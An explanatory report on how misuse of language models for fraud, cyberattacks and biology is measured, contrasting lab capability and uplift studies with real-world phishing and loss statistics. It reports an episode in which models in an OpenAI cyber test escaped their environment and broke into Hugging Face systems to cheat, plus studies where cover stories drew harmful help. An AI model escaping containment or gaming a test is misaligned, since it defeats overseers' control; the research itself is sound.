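# Measuring real-world misuse of language models, and why laboratory capability tests cannot replace it

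## Capability, uplift and misuse: what is being measured

Misuse of a language model, or adversarial use, means using the model to harm other people or their systems. Criminals use language models to write fraudulent messages and malicious software, and hacking groups with ties to governments use them to prepare intrusions. Some researchers give models harmful tasks under controlled conditions to find out what a model could do for an attacker. Others study records of real conversations, attacks and losses to find out who misuses models, how often and with what effect. A laboratory can run its tests whenever a new model comes out. Companies, police forces and victims hold the records, and many of them have reasons to keep them private, so the public knows much more about what models can do than about what attackers do with them.

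### Models, agents and who can see them at work

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then produces text, including computer code, in response to a written request, called a prompt. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The surrounding software carries out the action the model chooses and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. While a chat model can give someone an attack script, an agent can also run the script, read the error message and try a different one.

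Who can see misuse depends on how the developer releases the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists several degrees of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone may download. For measuring misuse, what matters most is whether people use the model through a provider, a company that runs it for others on computers it controls and offers it through a chat window or an interface that other programs can call. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so its staff can search the traffic and ban users. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless) and check users' identities.

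An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, and the developer cannot see how it is used or recall the copies. Users can also remove its safeguards far more easily. Companies that host open-weight models for customers are providers like any other, but an attacker who wants privacy can avoid them. Even honest misuse figures from providers therefore cannot cover what happens on private machines.

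### Misuse, and attacks on the model itself

"Adversarial" has an older meaning in computer science that causes some confusion. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) recounts that much of the security research on machine learning before LLMs dealt with attacks against the models. It centered on adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that preserve its meaning but drastically change the model's prediction. Researchers first found them in image recognition. Even then, critics objected that most of this work dealt with abstract and unrealistic scenarios.

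Attacks of this kind continue against LLMs. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker takes over a model's behaviour by planting instructions in material it will read, such as a web page. The target is the model or the person relying on it. Adversarial use means using the model against someone else, which doesn't require attacking the model. An example is a gang asking a chatbot to write a convincing fake letter from a bank.

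Jailbreaking belongs to both. It means writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and an attacker may do it to obtain malware. But counting jailbreaks is a poor way to measure misuse. Security researchers and bored teenagers also jailbreak models, and plenty of harmful requests, such as the one for the bank letter, need no jailbreak because they look ordinary.

The definition of misuse should also include intent. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Carter Musheno discusses the episode in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. By OpenAI's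 account, no person had set out to attack Hugging Face, so the intrusion was a failure to control a model and should not be counted as misuse. Nor should a security tester's request for attack code, if the company under test has given permission. That request may match a criminal's word for word, so it is often impossible to tell from the text of a conversation alone whether it was misuse.

### Four questions about one piece of malware

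Suppose a model, given a two-line request, writes a working program that steals the passwords saved in a browser. This raises the questions of whether the model can really do this, whether it helps anyone who has other tools, whether attackers use it, and whether harm follows. People tend to call all of these questions "risk", although each needs its own kind of evidence and the answers can differ.

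In a capability study, researchers give the model the task in a controlled setting, run the resulting program on a test machine and record whether it extracts any passwords. The result depends on the task. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Results also go out of date quickly because models keep improving. By May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was reporting that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete unaided had been doubling every few months.

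Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available to them. If a criminal forum sells a reliable password stealer for twenty dollars, the invented model adds little for a buyer who knows the forum, and perhaps a lot for a teenager who does not. Researchers usually measure this with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a comparison group attempts it with, say, only an internet connection. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate at a certain height. Each actor arrives with part of a ladder already built out of money, skill, equipment and contacts, and uplift is the rungs that the model adds. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the model, so a figure for novices does not carry over to experts.

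Two biology results, both in the CSIS piece, show how much the choice of task matters. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are successes divided by failures. If, hypothetically, one in five of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.) In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The two findings are compatible because writing a procedure and carrying it out are different tasks.

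Neither sort of experiment shows whether anyone with bad intentions has ever made the two-line request. To find out, investigators need traces of threat actors, the people or groups that carry out or prepare attacks, fraud or covert influence. These traces turn up in providers' logs, posts on criminal forums, malware recovered from victims' machines, and honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence strong that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers now use AI in their operations. They cite a developer's report from November 2025 that a threat actor had used the company's models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. One confirmed case of this kind proves that attackers do it, but establishing whether it is common also requires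 knowing how many intrusions there were in all.

Harm is the hardest of the four to establish. The password stealer may reach nobody, antivirus software may stop it, or the gang may use it to steal passwords it would have stolen anyway with the twenty-dollar version. Investigators need records of losses from victims, police or insurers, and an estimate of what would have happened without the model. Trends in attacks do not provide that estimate. Bengio and colleagues quote an industry figure that attempts to steal credentials rose 23% between 2024 and 2025, but they judge that AI's part in the growth of data and credential theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They think AI very likely did contribute to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords and similar information. They also warn that a recorded rise in attacks may partly reflect better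 detection.

Harm does not require an impressive capability, either. A model that only corrects the grammar of a scam letter could cost the letter's readers a lot of money, but few laboratories would think the task worth testing.

### Shares, totals and detectors

Prevalence is the share of conversations, accounts or attacks that involve misuse in a stated period. The denominator is the total number of conversations, accounts or attacks in that period. Suppose the provider of the invented model finds that 40 of its two million active accounts asked for password stealers in March, or one in 50,000. If one of the 40 belongs to a gang and produced 5,000 conversations, the share of conversations will look quite different from the share of accounts. Neither figure gives the share of password thefts in which the thief used a model, because the provider does not see thefts committed without its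 product.

What published figures on sexual deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, can tell us depends on their denominator. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The denominator is people, so the figure gives some idea of how many have been victims. A better-known estimate is that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. Its denominator is deepfake videos, so it would be the same whether there were a thousand of them or a billion. Other figures are counts with no denominator. In a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the monthly number of events involving generated content has risen significantly since 2021. This could be because there is more abuse or because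 people are searching for cases more often or more effectively.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so providers rely on automatic detectors. Two rates describe how good a detector is. Sensitivity is the share of real misuse that it flags. If 100 accounts are producing password stealers and the detector flags 60 of them, its sensitivity is 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent use that it flags. If the detector flags one in a thousand innocent accounts, a service with a million innocent accounts will have a thousand false alarms alongside the 60 correct ones. Sensitivity is harder to measure than the false-positive rate because it requires knowing about the misuse that the detector missed.

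Misuse can be measured once or continuously. A one-off audit counts the misuse in records from a fixed period. Continuous monitoring repeats the count with the same definitions and methods, so that a change in the figures can indicate a change in actual misuse. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an example of continuous monitoring, GPTracker, which collected custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. Over eight months it gathered more than 750,000 of them and held automated conversations with some. The researchers combined scores from a language model with manual checks and identified thousands that broke the store's rules, for example by assisting with illegal activities or sending users to malicious websites. Dividing those thousands by 750,000 would give the share of custom GPTs that broke the rules only if the researchers had examined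 the whole collection equally closely. Even then, that share would not measure how many people used the offending GPTs or for what.

### Documented harm without a rate

Most kinds of misuse have no reliable prevalence figure. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images well documented, but "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". They report similar gaps for most of the AI risks they studied. Documented cases include executives who approved transfers of millions to fraudsters and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as a relative. But most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than population surveys. Victims and institutions often don't report incidents because they are embarrassed or fear further harm, and investigators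 struggle to trace generated content to its maker, especially if the maker used an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues found little agreement, even among experts, on how common AI-enabled extortion is.

Later publications in 2026 have reported individual cases of misuse more often than rates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites campaigns, which the FBI has recorded since April 2025, in which attackers use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials, win their targets' trust and then try to get at accounts, sensitive information or money. This is good evidence that attackers use the method, but it doesn't show what share of impersonation fraud now involves a synthetic voice. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, a United Nations assessment, warned that if governments wait for clear evidence before acting,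 they may act too late to help.

For now, people guess at the scale of misuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study, which polled 272 experts in successive rounds. One anonymous participant put losses from financial scams that use AI above $20 billion a year, a level the participant called catastrophic. The figure could be right, but the comment includes no calculation. Checking it would require the total lost to scams, the share of that total in which a scammer used a model, and the amount the same victims would have lost anyway. Complaints to the police give at least a rough idea of the total, but nobody has yet systematically measured the share or how much the use of a model added to the losses.

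## Controlled studies of what models can do for an attacker

Laboratory researchers avoid these gaps by staging the misuse themselves, so they can count every attempt. Some put a criminal's questions to a model and grade the answers. Others have an agent attack a simulated company network, or run uplift studies with human participants. In results published in 2026, models gave scripted fraudsters little usable help and made no detectable difference to how many novices completed a biology procedure, yet two models broke into a well-protected simulated network in every run that finished. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in who played the attacker, whether the safeguards were on, whether anyone was defending and how old the models were.

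### Grading the answers to a fraudster's questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had little evidence to work from when it began studying fraud. Fraudsters hide what they do, and AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that reports don't always specify which models the criminals used or how well the defences worked. So the institute's researchers wrote the messages a criminal might send to a model.

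In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) studied three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and the impersonation of a chief executive to make staff hand over money or information. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios for realism. Each scenario had three versions, for a lone amateur, a lone criminal with technical skills and an organised group. The script for each version had twelve prompts, two for each stage of the crime, and did not change in response to the model's answers. One set of prompts stated the criminal purpose openly. Another asked for the same information under a cover story, such as research for a security presentation. The researchers also tested adding simple jailbreak instructions. In all they ran 20,088 evaluations, repeating each one five times.

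The study tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, the newest from autumn 2025. Twelve kept their developers' safety training. The other two were "uncensored" open-weight models, retrained to stop refusing requests.

Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each answer on two 6-point scales. The actionability scale measures whether a criminal could use the answer directly. A refusal scores 1, generic information 2, a draft that needs more work 3, ready-to-use material 4, and a tool that carries out the task 5 or 6. The information access scale compares the answer with what a web search would turn up. On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, the figures were 67.5% and 7.5%.

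A refusal scores 1 whether or not the model could have answered, so the 88.5% reflects the models' willingness to help as well as their ability. When the script used a cover story, the highest predicted score for actionability (3.26) went to an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024, and the lowest (1.45) went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable. Compared with an openly criminal request, the cover story raised scores by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The jailbreak instructions and the supposed criminal's skill made almost no difference.

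AISI's summary attributes the high-scoring answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards, but the two uncensored models, at least, cannot account for most of them. These two produced ready-to-use material or better 22.5% of the time, but they were only two of about thirty configurations, because the researchers ran several other models at more than one reasoning setting. If every configuration answered the same number of prompts, as the totals suggest, the two uncensored models produced roughly a quarter of the answers that scored high for actionability, and models that still had their developers' safety training produced the rest.

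Mai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their prompts took little effort, and they expect that more sophisticated jailbreaks would get more out of the models. They tested only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images and video. They also had no comparison group with a search engine and relied on experts to judge what a search would find. The 94% credible interval around the main figure is narrow, from 88.3% to 88.7%, but it applies only to these scripts.

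The study also had no victims. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment with human targets, in which AI-generated phishing emails deceived 11% of the older people who volunteered. A scam letter succeeds by persuading its reader, which a scale that gives its top grades for automation doesn't measure.

### Setting an agent loose on a simulated network

In a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, the model acts as an agent and pursues an attack goal on its own for hours or days. AISI's smaller range, The Last Ones, represents a weakly defended company, and its designers deliberately left a route through it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range's 32-step attack. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6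 of 10.

AISI then spent five months designing and building a harder test called Zero Energy, which is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, without planting a way in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI tested three OpenAI models without the cyber safeguards used in the public versions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

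GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and lost a twelfth to an infrastructure fault. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, takes the costs from AISI's technical report. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The often-quoted time of 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates the tests of that model to 10–13 November, before its release.

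GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was a capable model. The Decoder reports that it nearly completed The Last Ones, and AISI says it might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. AISI had expected the new range to stay difficult for a long time, but two models solved it the first time they tried.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this particular network. If the model's true success rate on it were below 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty. The result is much weaker evidence about company networks in general, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

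Zero Energy also differed from a real company in ways that mostly favoured the attacker. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an intruder who had already got inside would be, so the test shows little about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which had no defensive tools, the network ran automated protection software. But nobody was monitoring it, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly on simulated machines. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave an attacker less to find its way through but also fewer ways in.

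The absence of defenders probably matters most. Fifteen hours of experiments on a company's servers would give a competent security team time to notice. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence on this from separate tests. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored almost the same on evasion, at 52% and 51%. If models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in, tests on ranges without defenders will overstate how fast the danger is growing.

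Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI considers Zero Energy a hardened target. Evaluators have no common standard for how well defended a test network must be to count as hardened. This matters because OpenAI uses the term to define its "Critical" risk level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

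Members of the public who want help with an attack also have to get past the model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can try more than once.

AISI may also have underestimated the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Zorz says the models could do better with, for example, better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

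### Comparing people who have a model with people who don't

Measuring how much a model helps an attacker requires human participants. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model, so that the model is the only systematic difference between the two groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant trial that CSIS cites, the largest laboratory trial of this kind in biology. The researchers recruited people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to work alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

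The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The study had no one acting as a defender. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

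The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second, called the risk ratio, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

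The interval is so wide because few participants finished. When Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant roughly 12% of the model group succeeding, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling. If ten people in the model group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect its designers had planned for, but it does not rule out a smaller one that would still worry a biosecurity official.

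Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The model group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

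The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle equipment. The models also made frequent mistakes on the task of analysing DNA sequences, and a novice would struggle to spot such mistakes. The trial also left out obstacles that an attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous procedure.

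When the work stays on a computer, models of the same generation help novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The sample was small, and ten participants alternated between the two conditions, but the effect is too large for these limitations to explain. It also fits the earlier finding that models help non-experts write a protocol. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them.

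The evidence that models help people to plan attacks is weaker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with a model or with public tools alone. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans earned expert-level ratings for their instructions across the domains, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological plans. In an earlier trial by the research institute RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the plans made with models from summer 2023 did not differ significantly from those made without them.

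The largest recent trial in cybersecurity also came from RAND, at AISI's request. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of whom had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical training, attempted three simulated attacks. Most differences between the groups were not significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Safeguards were at least partly on, and half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

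This null result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that runs Anthropic's models as agents. Using models available in April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. In the original trial, people had spent up to eight hours on these challenges with a chatbot and mostly failed.

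The retest had no comparison group, and RAND's own staff operated the agent, so it was not a trial. But it shows that the earlier result depended on people having to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves. An agent removes that step for anyone who can install it. In a biology laboratory, somebody still has to handle the cells, so the result from Hong and colleagues may be less outdated. But the models they tested are more than a year old, and nobody has published a repeat of the trial with current ones.

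The table compares the four tests with the most bearing on misuse.

| | Fraud study | Zero Energy | Biology trial | Cyber trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A fixed script of twelve prompts | The model, alone, as an agent | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 157 people, from novices to technical users |
| Safeguards | On, except in two uncensored models | Off | Safety classifiers off | At least partly on |
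| Defender | None, and no victim | Automated protection, no security team | None | None |
| What counts as success | A high grade for the text of an answer | Administrative control of the research network | Physical samples that meet a set standard | Completion of a simulated attack |
| Models | 14 models, the newest from autumn 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, all from 2026 | Leading models of June–August 2025 | Leading chatbots of 2025 |
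| Held fixed | Wording and order of the prompts | Network, goal and starting position | Tasks, materials and working hours | Challenges and time allowed |
| Left out | Images, voice, persistent attackers | Human attackers, live defenders, cloud services | Buying materials, joining the tasks together | Agents, live defenders |

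## Why a laboratory result does not give a rate of misuse

Nobody in these tests had decided to commit a crime. The researchers supplied the motive along with the equipment. Outside the laboratory, an attack takes place only if somebody wants to carry it out, and a model plays a part only if that person chooses to use one. The harm that attackers do with a model in a year is roughly a product of five numbers:

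harm = actors with a motive × share who adopt the model × attempts per adopter × share of attempts that succeed × damage per success

A capability test helps estimate only the share of misuse attempts that succeed, and only partly, because success also depends on the target's defences and on steps that the test leaves out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, defines such a capability as a potential and states that actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and whether anything filters the output. Test designers also have to assume some kind of attacker. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), automated tests, attacks staged by experts and uplift trials each rest on different assumptions about the attacker.

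Even a correct value for the product would overstate the damage the model adds, since some attackers would have done the same damage without it.

### When the bottleneck lies elsewhere

Suppose a gang uses a language model to send fake invoices to small companies. Each month it persuades ten companies to pay an average of $5,000 each, and it controls enough bank accounts to receive ten payments before the banks close them. Then it switches to a new model and persuades twenty companies a month, but it can still receive only ten payments. By choosing the ten largest invoices, it might raise the average payment to $5,500. The harm would then rise by only 10%, from $50,000 to $55,000 a month, even though the new model is twice as persuasive.

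Problems with a bank account can stop real fraudsters, however well they write their emails. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a city government office in Oregon that wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account in April 2025 after an email scam. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of another victim's complaint the month before, and the office's own bank was able to recall the money.

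Losses from misuse can rise while the model and its laboratory score stay the same. Suppose there are 1,000 such gangs, and each defrauds eight companies a month without the model and ten with it. If 50 gangs use the model, it adds 100 victims and $500,000 in losses a month. If somebody then sells access as a cheap subscription and the number of gangs using it rises to 600, the added losses rise twelvefold to $6 million a month.

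In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a product of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and multiplied the chances of completing each step. Multiplying the chances limits how much an improvement at one step can raise the success rate of the whole attack. If an attack needs five steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 33% of the time, and a model that makes one step certain raises that only to 41%.

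For one of the nine, an attack with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each number would change as models scored higher on two standard hacking tests. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. When Murray and colleagues had a language model make the estimates in the experts' place, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower.

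In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculation suggested that the AI of 2025 was already raising expected losses, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which seems right. Better hacking tests would mostly refine the estimates the experts already disagreed about least.

### What makes attackers adopt a model

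*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) centers on whether attackers take up a capability. The two Cisco researchers start from the usual parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Designing a test of malware writing, for example, involves identifying a hazard. The test score gives some idea of frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it does not show whether they have any reason to prefer that tool to what they already use.

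Lukošiūtė and Swanda name four things that would give attackers a reason to adopt a model. It might cut the cost of an existing operation, or let a gang target many victims at once. It might be easy enough for people with little skill to use. Or it might help an attack get past existing defences. For example, a scammer may expect an email without mistakes to escape the spam filter. The consequences then depend on who adopts the model and what they want, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables people to attack who could not have done so before.

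To try out the scheme, they wrote 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack, such as how to search part of a Linux system for access keys. Each question had a neutral version and one that revealed the malicious purpose. They put the questions to three leading models of 2024 and ran each experiment five times. They also checked the answers to the neutral versions, either by looking for key phrases or by running the code.

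| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with the neutral questions | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Answered the neutral questions correctly | 55% | 52% | 33% |
| Complied when the purpose was plain | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Complied with cybercrime requests from HarmBench, an older test | 8% | 13% | 34% |

The HarmBench requests are blunt, along the lines of asking how to hack into someone's online accounts. A developer who relied on them would conclude that its model refuses most criminals, although the same model answers nearly everything a careful criminal would ask. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this kind of chatbot help only moderate. The help sped up familiar techniques but did not let anyone attack on a much larger scale, and complete novices still could not carry out a whole attack.

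The study collected no data on adoption, so that judgement rested on reasoning about attackers, and it is now dated. None of the 100 questions covered breaking into a network or moving through it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected accuracy to rise and warned that accessible, automated tools would change their assessment. Since then, the RAND team has shown that an agent can complete simulated attacks with almost no expertise from its operator. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's method would now give a more worrying answer about novices, which counts in its favour.

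### Has AI produced a surge in phishing?

Phishing is an example of a capability shown in the laboratory that did not lead to a clear surge in reported attacks. Language models write fluent, personal emails very cheaply, and experiments had shown that such emails deceive people. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that counts reported phishing websites, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away internet domain names. The count then stayed roughly level into 2024.

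If losing a source of free web addresses cut phishing so sharply, the supply of addresses probably limited scammers more than the supply of prose did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite a 2012 argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, to put off everyone except the most gullible and spend time only on people who are likely to pay. Flawless English does not help a scammer who works this way. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been adopting models gradually and that the rise would come later.

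The number of phishing attacks had not clearly surged by the middle of 2026. APWG (2026) counted 3.8 million in 2025, against 3.76 million in 2024. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), June 2026 had 425,808 attacks, the most in any month since April 2023, which had 597,789. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025* gives 1.28 million for the whole second quarter of 2023, so May and June of that year must have averaged about 341,000 each. The monthly average for the second quarter of 2026 was about 357,000, which is about 5% higher than that May and June average, although models had improved enormously in the three years between.

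These counts depend on what people report. In its *Trends Report Q2 2024*, APWG suspected that a fall in its count that spring was partly due to email providers making it harder for users to report phishing. Other counts differ from APWG's and from one another. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows 43% more phishing reports in May to July 2026 than in the previous three months. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) shows phishing emails falling from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June, while APWG's count of websites rose. For 2025, the complaints site Fraud.org reports an 85% increase in phishing and spoofing complaints in *New Report*, but the FBI's count of the same type of complaint fell by 1%.

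Attack counts also don't measure how often attacks succeed. APWG counts phishing websites, so an email that persuaded more of its readers to visit the same website would raise the success rate without changing the count. Losses are closer to what matters, and the FBI's figures for phishing and spoofing losses have changed a great deal.

| FBI figures for phishing and spoofing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
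|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Reported losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Average loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| Complaints from people aged 60 or over | 2,856 | 23,252 | 48,064 |

Complaints fell by 36% in two years, while losses grew more than elevenfold. Complaints from older people rose seventeenfold in that time, so some of this may reflect a change in who reports or how the FBI classifies what they report. But the change in age does not explain the growth in losses, because losses among everyone else rose from $15.4 million to $138.8 million even as their complaints halved.

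Better-written emails could have contributed to this, but so could many other things. Only 803 of the complaints from 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $10.3 million, but victims can seldom tell whether a model wrote an email. More generally, Bengio and colleagues say that incident reports rarely let anyone confidently attribute a trend to AI.

There is one hint that phishing gangs have recently started using models in large numbers. PhishFort's *Digital Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reproduces figures from Hoxhunt, a security company, which found signs of AI assistance in under 5% of sampled phishing emails for most of 2025. That share then rose fourteenfold in one month over the holidays and stayed high. The sample is Hoxhunt's own, and the result depends on how well the company recognises machine-written text. If the result is even roughly right, use of models rose sharply while APWG's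 phishing count rose by only 14% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and remained below its level of a year earlier. This is what one would expect if gangs now used models to write their emails but still lacked something else they needed to launch many more attacks.

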